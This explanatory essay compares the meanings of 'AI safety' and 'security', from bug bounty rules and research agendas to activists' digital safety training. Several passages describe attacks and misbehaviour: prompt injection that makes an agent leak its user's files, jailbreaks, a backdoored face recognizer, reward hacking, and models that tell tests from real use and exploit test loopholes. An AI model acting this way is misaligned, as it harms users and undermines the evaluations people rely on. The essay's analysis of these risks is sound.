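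Companies have written this reasoning into their rules. Google (2023) declined to reward people for showing that one of its AI products could do something harmful that was "already possible with other tools". OpenAI (2026) likewise excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information "easily findable via search engines".

Security specialists consider a safeguard that developers built to stop certain answers to have failed if somebody gets past it, regardless of how useful the answer was. Qi and colleagues argue that researchers should study attacks on safeguards as a problem in its own right, because the same kind of failure may do more damage as models become more powerful.

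The critics are right about a single answer that is available elsewhere, but to dismiss the jailbreak itself they need two further assumptions. The first is that published information is as useful as a model's help, but a model may also gather scattered facts, correct a reader's mistakes and answer follow-up questions. The second is that the jailbreak works only for harmless questions. Even if it has produced only a harmless answer so far, the developer would want to know whether it also works for harmful questions.

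The security argument treats every broken safeguard as a failure, whether the result is a rude joke or a detailed recipe for a weapon, so it doesn't help a company decide which to fix first. It may also set a standard that nobody can meet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that it suspected no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It also acknowledged that many users found the safeguards on its model Fable 5 too broad. A company that blocked everything resembling a dangerous request would turn away more people with legitimate ones.

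The security argument is much stronger when the company has said what the safeguard must withstand. The National Research Council thought that a security policy should specify both what to protect and the circumstances in which the protection must hold, and that without the circumstances it was too general to be useful. Unlike "The chatbot should be polite," the rule "No user should be able to get detailed help with a biological weapon, even by trying repeatedly" meets this standard, and a single success would violate the rule.

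Both arguments applied to an incident in the summer of 2026. Someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, including a demonstration of how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including older and rival ones, could produce the same demonstration, and that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work. This was the critics' argument, though Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger of its own product. Anthropic still trained an improved classifier, a program that screens for forbidden material, to block the behaviour. It said that it blocks some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, as a precaution. By its account, the bypass unlocked only tasks of this kind, which is a good reason to repair the safeguard without treating the incident as an emergency.

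A safeguard that fails against attackers can still be worth having. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring its performance separately for people who attack the model and people who don't. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, because most users never try to get around the refusal. People who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun fall somewhere between attackers and ordinary users, and Qi and colleagues give the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

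### Where companies send the reports

Axios suggested watching which security issues AI companies prioritise in their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These programs show how a company's staff apply the words "safety" and "security" to the reports they receive. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 program rules of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What the researcher finds | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
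|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that gives users access they shouldn't have | Vulnerability reward program | Security Bug Bounty | Public bug bounty |
| Hidden text that takes over another person's AI agent | Vulnerability reward program, if it changes the victim's account or assets | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time | No explicit rule in the public policy |
| An ordinary jailbreak | Feedback button in the product, for the AI safety teams | Outside the Safety Bug Bounty | Separate email address for model safety |
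| A universal jailbreak on biological threats | Feedback button in the product | Private bounty of up to $50,000 | Bounty for accepted applicants of up to $35,000 |

The companies differ most over prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page or an email and an AI agent that reads it follows the instruction. The agent might then send its user's private files to the attacker. Most cybersecurity specialists would call this a security failure, because an adversary has stolen confidential information. OpenAI nevertheless sends reports of it to its Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened in March 2026 for serious risks that may not "meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Its safety and security teams both sort the reports and can pass them to each other.

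Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, researchers could earn a reward for a prompt injection that was invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account. In October 2025 Google moved AI issues from that program into a new one with a single reward table for abuse and security, as Kotsovinos and Flynn explained in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (2025). According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the new program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. A researcher would therefore probably have to show what the injection did to somebody's account or data.

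Anthropic separates flaws in the company's software from problems with the model's answers. The May 2026 version of its public bug bounty covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements made up by a model). A jailbreak has an adversary and a hallucination usually doesn't, so the grouping can't be based on intent, but both need the same sort of repair. Programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing the code, while a bad answer may require more training for the whole model. Kotsovinos and Flynn give this reason for Google's feedback button, which also records the model version and the user's context for the safety teams.

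Google also had administrative reasons. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who performs it, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess. The program pays only the first person to report a flaw, but its staff found it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks were the same, and thought a model might have infinitely many. They still acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

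A company's idea of security can be broader than what it pays researchers to find. Anthropic gives no rewards for denial-of-service attacks, although these threaten availability, one of the three classic properties of security. It forbids researchers to disrupt its services, so rewarding such attacks would contradict its own rules. It also excludes physical break-ins and attacks involving insiders.

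Even when judging leaks, Google considered what they would reveal beyond what was already public. Under its rules, extracting training data qualified only if the data were sensitive and not public, and stealing a model qualified only if the attacker obtained the exact design or weights of a confidential one. This resembles the critics' argument about jailbreaks, but it fits the security definition because published information is no longer confidential.

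The special bounties for biological threats combine the two sides of the jailbreak dispute, because a researcher has to show both that a safeguard is broadly broken and that the answers it lets through are harmful. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions. Accepted participants receive a confidential set of harmful biological questions and try to get past the company's classifiers. Anthropic pays only for substantial amounts of harmful information, and pays more when the answers are more detailed and accurate. OpenAI runs a similar private program and in 2026 doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Its rewards for conventional flaws go higher. In November, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the new maximum for exceptional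 critical findings.

All these programs depend on staff reproducing what the researcher saw, which is difficult when a model gives different answers to the same input. Google's reviewers described not knowing whether a report was wrong or the problem appeared only "about once every hundred times". OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, which makes reports easier to check. But an attacker who sent 10,000 agents an injection that works once in a hundred times would still take over about 100 of them.

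## How "AI safety" came to include misuse and loss of control

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays people to report attacks, but ten years earlier the best-known research agenda in AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), was almost entirely about accidents. It described its subject as accident risk, "often referred to as 'AI safety' in public discussions".

The concern behind the term is older. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) dates its rise to the mid-2000s, when researchers were discussing machines that might one day surpass human intelligence. They were more concerned with protecting humanity from such a machine than with human attackers. Loss of control was therefore one of the field's first subjects, and misuse was added later.

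### An office robot without an enemy

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI and two American universities, thought talk of superintelligent machines often became too speculative. They looked for problems researchers could study in existing systems. They defined an accident as a case where designers have a task in mind but the system they build for it produces "harmful and unexpected results".

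"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The designers might give it the wrong objective. If it is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, an example of what researchers call reward hacking. Or the designers might know what they want but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object. The robot can also cause harm as it learns, by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket, or when it applies habits from the office on a factory floor.

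Nobody attacks the robot in any of these cases. Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security and abuse as "related problems in safety", and distinguished security from abuse in a footnote. A criminal who fools a face recognition system is attacking a legitimate AI system, which is a security problem, while one who trains an AI system to break into websites is committing abuse, which people in AI policy now usually call misuse.

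The robot that disables its vision is a small example of the problem described by the argument about loss of control, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarise in *What Is AI Safety?*. According to the argument, AI systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision as they become more capable. Money, computers and other resources will usually help them achieve those goals, whatever they are. A system with a slightly wrong goal could therefore compete with people for resources, although nobody designed it to. The argument assumes that training won't reliably correct the goal. Amodei and colleagues didn't rely on this argument, because they thought that accidents in factories and hospitals were reason enough to do the research.

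### How attackers entered the field

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made attackers part of its main agenda for machine learning (ML) safety. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The new paper called for models that could withstand adversaries as well as rare events, and for developers to detect malicious use of models. It kept faulty objectives on the list under the name "alignment", and also proposed using machine learning to defend computers against cyberattacks.

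Researchers had a technical reason for studying accidents and attacks together. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train one model to score another's behaviour and train the other to get high scores. If the scoring model has a flaw, the model being trained may find and exploit it, much as an attacker would. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a program that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and hit other boats. Nobody meant any harm, but a scoring system that could resist deliberate cheating would also have prevented this accident.

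Attackers can also make an otherwise reliable model dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face recognition system that controls entry to a building. An attacker who tampered with its training could teach it to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The system would work normally for everybody else, so the owner could test it for months without noticing.

They left privacy, fairness and ethics out of the agenda, describing them as related areas that they "strongly support". The agenda therefore covered a criminal who tricks a face recognition system, but not a system that works badly for people with dark skin.

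### What the term covers in 2026

Governments adopted a similar list at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, where they named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the "safety risks" of the most advanced AI. They also commissioned a regular scientific assessment. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines a safe AI system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and a secure system as one "resilient to technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of its source code.

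The division between these two definitions is closer to the one some engineers make by the direction of harm than to one based on intent. A swindler who gets a chatbot to write fraudulent letters and a thief who copies the model both act on purpose, but the first creates a safety problem and the second a security problem.

Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable answers. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that models might behave differently when observed, as some simulated organisms had evolved to do. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in tests. Both behaviors make safety tests less trustworthy, but a model can show them while people still have full control of it.

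The definition is narrower than the report, in which Bengio and colleagues also cover "systemic" risks such as unemployment. If a translation program works perfectly and translators lose their jobs, nobody has misused it and it hasn't malfunctioned. But the 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety to "inclusion", which suggests that he would define its scope differently.

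AI companies use "safety" in much the same way as the International AI Safety Report. The report counts 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, a document that sets out how a company will manage the risks of its most capable models. Under its April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or speed up the development of AI itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covers misuse and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2023 policy introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and the higher levels required the company to protect its models from theft. Under the report's definitions, that protection would count as security.

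### The case for a broad meaning

A patient poisoned by a wrong dose from a chatbot suffers just as much whether the chatbot misread a guideline, a criminal tampered with it, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. Doctors and regulators may not know the cause for weeks. A safety body that could act only on accidents would first have to establish that nobody intended the harm. Some protections also work whatever the cause. For example, a pharmacy that refuses any dose above a fixed limit will catch both honest mistakes and forged instructions.

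Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend an even broader meaning, which they call the Safety Conception. On this view, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think most researchers would agree if asked, but that many don't apply this definition in practice. Work on algorithmic bias or surveillance aims to reduce harm, yet people in the field often treat it as marginal and reserve "AI safety" for future catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object because the boundaries of a field affect who gets invited to advise politicians and whose work other researchers read. They want people to judge each project by how much harm it could prevent.

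Their argument about who should take part in the discussion is persuasive, but people trying to prevent a harm still need to know its cause. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so the recipient will notice if noise has changed it. But a forger could change the message and calculate a new checksum, so to stop the forger, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. If the sender described the checksum only as a "safety measure", the recipient might wrongly assume that it also prevented forgery.

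Lin and colleagues accept that a broad term can be useful in public debate and high-level policy. For technical work, they would separate AI safety from AI security by whether harm is intended, and limit security to attacks on the AI system itself. This leaves no obvious place for some kinds of misuse. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards writes a thousand convincing letters to pensioners at a swindler's request. The swindler intends the harm, so it isn't an accident, but nobody has attacked the chatbot either. Amodei and colleagues listed this kind of misuse separately in 2016, as "abuse".

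### Words borrowed from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) objects that AI developers use the language of safety engineering and cybersecurity without properly applying the methods behind it. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper and, in the same month, announced a new AI assessment service in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), so the company stood to gain from demand for stricter assessments.

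Khlaaf's first complaint is that developers who equate alignment with safety can avoid looking for hazards that an aligned system might still pose. In engineering, a "requirement" states what a system should do to satisfy the people who want it. She considers alignment a requirement because it makes the system follow somebody's goals and values. Safety engineers also ask what harm the system might do even if it meets every requirement. For example, a cleaning robot that polishes a floor exactly as its owner asked is aligned with the owner's wishes, but it is still unsafe if a visitor could slip on the polished floor.

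Alignment researchers could reply that they never wanted robots to follow orders so literally. Amodei and colleagues wanted the robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints", which would presumably rule out dangerous floors. But somebody still has to identify the hazards the constraints should cover, and Khlaaf argues that developers need a systematic way to do this.

She makes a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to make a model give harmful answers. Khlaaf thinks much of this is stress testing, which looks for unusual inputs that make a system fail. A customer who knows the older meaning might assume the developer had tested its ability to detect an attack, when it had only collected bad answers. She warns that borrowed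 terms can give people "a false sense of assurance and safety".

Khlaaf also rejects certifying a general-purpose model as safe for everything. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, and a self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. She wants developers to specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system should work properly, and to assess the risks of each application separately. By this standard, Doctronic could try to show that its system safely renews certain drugs for certain patients in Utah, but the maker of a general chatbot couldn't simply declare it safe.

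Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that older software safety methods would not carry over to machine learning, because nobody writes explicit instructions for what a model does. Khlaaf largely agrees. She rejects methods designed for parts that fail at random, and admits that engineers can't yet quantify many of the risks of AI or prove how a model will behave. In the meantime, Khlaaf would limit each assessment to a defined use, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues called for new research on models in general.

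Some of the engineers' vocabulary has since reached AI policy. Bengio and colleagues define a "safety case" as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context", which is close to what Khlaaf wanted, but they define "red-teaming" in the way she criticised.

### The people around the machine

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the problems from the 2016 paper with real failures. In one of these, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator who should have intervened was looking at a phone. Amodei and colleagues' categories describe the danger of letting a machine learn in public. But Uber's managers could also have reviewed the operators' behaviour, and they rarely did. US accident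 investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

The second case is a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car's Autopilot didn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it at any time but had come to rely on it too much, and the car's checks on the driver's attention were ineffective. In both crashes, people didn't use the human safeguard as the designers expected.

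In another case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws kept patients' records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The program ended before doctors trusted Watson enough to use it on patients. The case therefore shows how a tool can be unsuitable for its setting, but not that the tool injured anyone.

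Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety researchers concentrate too much on what developers control, such as the reward, and too little on managers, users and bystanders. They also question the assumption that designers mean well. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treated a "side effect" as something the designer had overlooked, but a company may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on somebody else. Their examples include poorly paid workers who label disturbing images, and people whose faces companies collect to train recognition systems. These harms occur while developers are building a system, so a test of the finished model would miss them.

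Raji and Dobbe's cases show that the technical categories from 2016 can leave out the most useful remedy. Uber, for example, could have supervised its operators as well as improved its software's recognition of pedestrians. But there are only a few cases, and Raji and Dobbe chose them to fit the categories, so they can't show how often accidents have social causes.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that technical fixes have limits and that policy is essential, but they say that technical researchers should use the skills they have. This division of labour is reasonable if others do the policy work and have comparable influence. The title of Dobbe's (2025) response to the first International AI Safety Report, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, suggests that he was not satisfied. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes several ways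 the safety and ethics camps deal with each other, from open confrontation to working separately in peace. It favours "critical bridging", in which both camps work on shared problems.

### Andrew Ng and "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, would rather drop the term "AI safety". In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, Ng (2025) argues that the term wrongly suggests the technology itself can be unsafe. Nobody worries about "laptop safety", he writes, because a laptop is harmful only if somebody uses it badly. A badly built aircraft, however, may crash even with a skilled pilot. Ng thinks AI is more like the laptop. He wants to stop harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes and unsafe medical diagnoses, and prefers the term "responsible AI" because it puts the duty on the people who build and use AI.

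We can test the claim with his comparison to an aircraft. A model resembles the aircraft if it contains a fault that can cause harm even when a careful person uses it. The hidden backdoor that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is such a fault. Companies often build many products on one model, so a single backdoor could affect all of those products, however responsibly each company behaved. Ng is more convincing when he says that the danger depends on the application. Khlaaf reached a similar conclusion, although she wanted more demanding assessments and Ng wanted faster development. Ng also blames the Bletchley summit for slowing AI in Europe without making anyone safer, but his letter gives no evidence for this.

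"Responsible AI" is ambiguous too. Stuart Battersby of Chatterbox Labs, which sells AI safety products, says in TechTarget's *The AI market does not understand AI safety* that the term often refers to governance, meaning a company's policies and procedures. The article contrasts this with AI safety, which it treats as whether a model produces harmful content. A customer who confuses the two might think a model is safe because its maker has a good policy.

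### How "trust and safety" gave the word a second meaning

The idea that safety is about content comes largely from online platforms. Around 2000 the auction site eBay set up a trust and safety department because its customers had to send money to strangers, some of whom defrauded them. Social networks later used the same name for teams that dealt with harassment, hate speech, child abuse and terrorist propaganda. Day to day, these teams decided what users could post and removed the rest.

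Companies that make chatbots and image generators face similar decisions about what their products should output, and they adopted much of the same vocabulary. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 with a "safety checker" that blocked sexual pictures. Google gives programmers who use its Gemini models "safety settings" for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Companies can use "safety" in this sense without taking a view on whether people might lose control of AI.

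Developers can train a model to refuse to tell a racist joke in much the same way as they train it to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and they can test both with lists of forbidden requests, so it is natural for an engineer to use one word for both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe "safety evaluation" as including tests for hate speech and for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. But someone who complains that "AI safety" has made a chatbot prudish may not object when it refuses to help make chemical weapons.

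A combined score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a company tests a model with 950 requests for offensive text and 50 requests for help with chemical weapons. The model refuses all 950 of the first kind and 40 of the second. The company could truthfully report a safety score of 99%, even though the model helped with one in five of the requests about weapons.

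## Why many activists and human-rights advocates speak of safety

Police and intelligence agencies usually describe their work as providing security, but a dissident whose phone they tap may ask whose security they mean. *Preventing Preemption* (Kazansky, 2021) describes a 2018 training course at which 20 human-rights defenders from 16 countries prepared for a raid on an imaginary charity. The United Nations and many charities use "human-rights defender" for people who work to protect rights, including activists and journalists. Raids on real organisations have become more common, partly because countries such as Russia and India have passed national security laws that treat rights groups as foreign agents. The participants suggested keeping copies of files in another place, choosing a spokesperson in advance and checking the local law. Officials would call such a raid a security measure,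 while the charity would call it an attack and use "security measure" for precautions such as copying the files.

People with no political role can be in a similar position. The Los Angeles police ran Operation LASER from 2011 to 2019. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, officers used data-mining software to score people on how likely they were to commit crimes, then targeted those with high scores. The program's creators compared it to removing tumours with a laser. The coalition is a community group based in Skid Row, a poor district of the city. Its co-founder Hamid Khan says in Just Tech's *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* that it formed in response to a national scheme for reporting suspicious behaviour, which the US government set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

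Activists like these have reason to want a word for protection that doesn't bring the police to mind, and many of them say "safety". Most of the harm they worry about is deliberate, so they rarely use the word to mean protection from accidents.

### Mariame Kaba's distinction

In *Towards the horizon of abolition*, John Duda interviews Mariame Kaba, an American organiser who campaigns to abolish prisons and the police. They spoke during Donald Trump's first presidency and discussed why so many people find it hard to imagine a world without prisons. Kaba says this is partly because these institutions make most people feel secure, and adds, "I don't mean safe, I mean secure."

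Kaba describes security as "a function of the weaponized state", which relies on guns and fear to keep away frightening people. She argues that terrible things still happen, and that police and prisons are themselves violent. People can therefore feel secure without being safe. This is close to the old sense of "security" as overconfidence, found in *Macbeth*.

Kaba sees safety as something people build together. She describes sitting in a church with neighbours after a group of young men had mugged an older man. She and her neighbours tried to work out, without turning to the police, what had led the young men to do it and how to deal with both the victim's fear and the hardship in the young men's lives.

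People often ask Kaba what abolitionists would do about rapists and murderers. She responds by asking what the present system does about them, since most rapists never appear in court. This is a good reply to the assumption that police guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how much violence there would be without them, because police may deter some crimes even if they solve few. Kaba doesn't claim to have a ready substitute, and calls finding one "a collective project".

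Someone could agree with Kaba about the police but not about the word "security". A tenants' association that shared her view of the police, for example, might still pay a neighbour to watch the entrance at night and call this security.

### What defenders in four African countries reported

For *Use of digital security tools by human rights defenders in African contexts*, Ilori (2025) asked 41 defenders about their work and the threats they face. Eleven were in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and ten each in Kenya, Senegal and Zimbabwe, and more than half were women. They answered a survey of mostly open-ended questions between October 2024 and February 2025, and some also gave interviews. Ilori also surveyed the developers of 11 digital security tools. HURIDOCS, an organisation that helps rights groups manage information, hosted the study.

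About 27 of the defenders (65%) believed that the state had them under surveillance, and about 35 (85%) said that the political environment harmed their work. One in the Congo wrote, "Sometimes it is difficult to make reports for fear of kidnapping." Another said that defenders there were afraid to speak because people might label them collaborators with rebels or with Rwanda. All ten Kenyans thought the political climate had become more repressive since a new administration took office in 2022.

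These figures record what defenders believe, and Ilori did not inspect their phones for spyware. The study also includes figures from the telephone company Orange, which reported 26 requests from the Congolese authorities to intercept communications in 2017 and 18 in 2022. Requests for customers' data rose from 981 to 1,228 over the same period. Orange's figures don't separate requests about activists from those about ordinary crime.

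The sample is also small. Even if Ilori had picked the 41 people at random from all the defenders in these countries, the true figure could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower than 65%. Ilori cautions that the findings don't necessarily represent Africa as a whole. Still, whether or not anybody is listening, the fear makes defenders watch what they say and leads some to avoid security tools because using them might attract attention.

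Ilori defines "digital security" as protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, disruption or modification. A cybersecurity specialist could accept this definition unchanged. But Ilori writes that most African governments justify their surveillance as protecting national security, so the word "security" describes both what human-rights defenders need and the official reason for spying on them.

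### Training that starts with the software

Only 20% of Ilori's respondents had advanced digital security skills. Charities run courses to teach these skills, but many courses and handbooks have largely recommended software. *Threat Modelling and Risk Mitigation* examines a 2008 booklet for activists whose chapter on computer security gives advice, such as using the Linux operating system and the Firefox browser, without analysing any threats.

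The same advice can help one person and harm another. In *What harms may come?*, Kazansky (2021) quotes a trainer who joked that every technologist gives the same answer, "just use Tor, use Signal". Tor hides an internet user's location, and Signal is an encrypted messaging app. At the time, Signal required a phone number to open an account, which could expose people to further surveillance. Some governments block Tor, and slow rural connections can make it useless.

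Secure software also has to suit the conditions in which defenders work. More than half of Ilori's respondents struggled with problems such as power cuts, old devices, unreliable connections and expensive data, and many relied on WhatsApp and Facebook because these were easier to get and use. Few of their colleagues used the specialised tools, which made secure communication harder still, since an encrypted app is of little use without contacts who also use it.

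### The Safety Reboot

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) is an international network of groups working on internet access and rights. In 2016 its women's rights programme gathered staff and allies to quickly write a curriculum that would give trainers an alternative to existing courses. In *This is a WE thing* (2024), an APC podcast episode about the project, one of the organisers recalls that existing courses focused on tools and paid too little attention to activists' lives.

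They called the result the "FTX: Safety Reboot". FTX stands for Feminist Tech eXchange, the name of a gathering APC held in Cape Town in 2008. APC's *Welcome to the FTX* says the curriculum is for trainers who work with women's-rights and sexual-rights activists. Its five main modules cover online gender-based violence, creating safe online spaces, mobile phones, risk assessment, and feminist principles for the internet.

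A trainer with enough time first sends participants a questionnaire, then interviews at least half of them for up to an hour each. The trainer uses the answers to choose among three kinds of activity. "Starter" activities get people talking, "deepening" activities explore the subject, and "tactical" activities let them practise. Helen Nyinakiiza, a Ugandan trainer who helped write the curriculum, describes a game in which participants learn to recognise, respond to and document different forms of online violence. The curriculum is meant to fill either two hours or four days.

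Suppose a man publishes intimate pictures that his former girlfriend sent him. If she had taken a course on encryption, she might have sent them through a secure app, but even an app that worked perfectly would not have prevented this, because he was the person she meant to receive them. Now she needs to know how to get the pictures removed, how to keep evidence, and who will support her.

The organisers said "exchange" instead of "training" because they thought everyone who came had some expertise to share, but they don't give a similar reason for "safety". In the podcast they use "digital safety" and "digital security" side by side, and *Welcome to the FTX* describes the curriculum as a feminist contribution to "digital security capacity building".

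An illustrated account by Nadège, who interviewed several contributors, comes closest to an explanation. One of them, Shubha, says that people who "feel safe, protected and cared for" will come to understand security. On this view, safety is partly a feeling, and people need it before they can learn about passwords and encryption. Nadège adds that digital safety concerns bodies as well as devices. These remarks don't include Kaba's criticism of the state, so they don't show that APC chose the word "safety" to make the same point.

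### Methods from engineers and soldiers

Kazansky's research shows that trainers have often changed the methods of security work while keeping its name. For her doctoral thesis, which includes the chapter *Preventing Preemption*, she interviewed 50 people in 26 countries, attended 12 international events and analysed 120 documents. She found that many specialists who work with activists say "digital security" but deliberately distance it from military ideas. They also consider "computer security" too narrow because they think the field neglects people.

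She knows these specialists well. She had worked in the field since 2009, and Tactical Tech, a charity whose training manual she discusses, thanks her in its credits. These ties gave her access to private meetings. But she found most of her interviewees through international events, and she gives the most space to trainers. The activists who attend their courses might describe them differently.

One of the borrowed methods is threat modelling, which software engineers developed to find weaknesses in a system before they build it. Several trainers remembered first hearing of it around 2012, when engineers from technology companies began to help charities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, turned it into five questions for individuals. What do you want to protect? From whom? How likely is it that you'll need to protect it? How bad would it be if you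 failed? How much trouble will you take to prevent that?

The last question is the biggest change. One trainer complained that engineers learn to model "the perfect technical system" but not how to make compromises. A journalist may keep using an insecure app because her sources won't use any other. However, some of the engineers' language has survived. EFF's guide calls the things people value "assets", a word that critics find too cold for friends and beliefs.

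Other methods came from the military. Several trainers said that former soldiers, who had worked as private contractors in war zones, set up the first risk management rules in their organisations. A 2009 manual from the charity Protection International gives a formula that trainers often discuss:

risk = threats × vulnerabilities / capacities.

Suppose a trainer rates the threat of a police raid at 4, an office's vulnerability at 3 and its capacity to cope at 2. The risk is 4 × 3 / 2, or 6. The staff can't make the police less interested in them, but they can find a lawyer and keep copies of their files elsewhere. If this doubles their capacity, the risk falls to 3. People under threat can see from the formula that they have some power over what happens.

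It doesn't measure how likely the raid is. A safety engineer can often calculate a failure rate from records of worn-out parts, but the numbers here are judgements on an invented scale. Trainers disagreed about whether to use them. One asked, "how do you not get lost in the formula?" Another thought that numbers made the danger feel real and led people to change their habits.

Ready-made risk categories can also mislead. In 2016, at a meeting of a dozen specialists planning an online guide, one proposed sorting the guide's users into high, medium and low risk. A trainer from the Middle East and North Africa objected that an activist in her country might be at low risk one day and high risk the next, and find out only when arrested.

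The strongest attempt to redefine security came from trainers who wanted to treat digital, physical and psychological problems together. Their manual *Holistic Security*, published by Tactical Tech in 2016, describes security as "wellbeing in action" and draws on the black feminist poet Audre Lorde's idea of self-care. Tactical Tech defines a threat as any event that could harm "ourselves or our work". This could include exhaustion or a flood as well as hacking, so the definition drops the specialists' rule that a threat involves an adversary.

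Some military habits remained after the definition changed. The manual rejects constant vigilance but encourages people to analyse worrying events every day. Kazansky points out that this may add to the strain the manual is meant to relieve. She also found activists' security teams exchanging data about attacks with commercial cybersecurity companies. Their politics differ, but the same malicious software can threaten both a bank and a charity.

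### Managing surveillance or ending it

Some activists think digital security training, however caring, addresses the wrong problem. In 2019, members of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition spoke at a European conference whose audience included many digital security trainers. They said that predictive policing, in which officers use data to decide whom or where to watch, "isn't something we are going to solve with an encryption training".

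Kazansky reports that an audience member nevertheless asked whether the coalition might teach people in Los Angeles to use a secure computing system. Others asked about making policing more community-centred, or about meeting with the police to explain the harm. The speakers replied that everyday safety mattered to them too, but that they wanted to abolish the programs rather than help people live with them. They saw no use in talks because they thought the police intended the harm.

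The coalition has a good case against relying on software. If the police score people using arrest records and reports from officers on the street, encrypting a phone won't remove anyone from the list. The coalition also requested public records, sued when the police didn't respond, and spoke at public hearings. The police ended Operation LASER in 2019, but they were also under pressure from other critics and an official audit, so it is hard to say how much the coalition contributed.

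Trainers also have a good reply. One told Kazansky that for people in danger, "that danger can't wait for you to impact public policy". Another, who taught security and campaigned for limits on biometric technology, refused to rank the two kinds of work and said, "we need all the tools". Kazansky agrees that managing a risk is very different from removing its source, but she sees no clear line between daily protection and political change. For example, an organisation that loses its files in a raid may not survive to continue campaigning.

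### Keeping the word "security"

Human-rights advocates have a legal reason to keep the word "security". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, says that everyone has the right to "life, liberty and security of person". If the police detain an activist without reason, she can therefore claim that the state has violated her right to security.

Human security extends this idea beyond arrest and violence. The United Nations Development Programme's 1994 report listed seven parts: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. A family that can't afford to eat lacks food security even if no army threatens its country, and a journalist who fears prison for her articles lacks political security.

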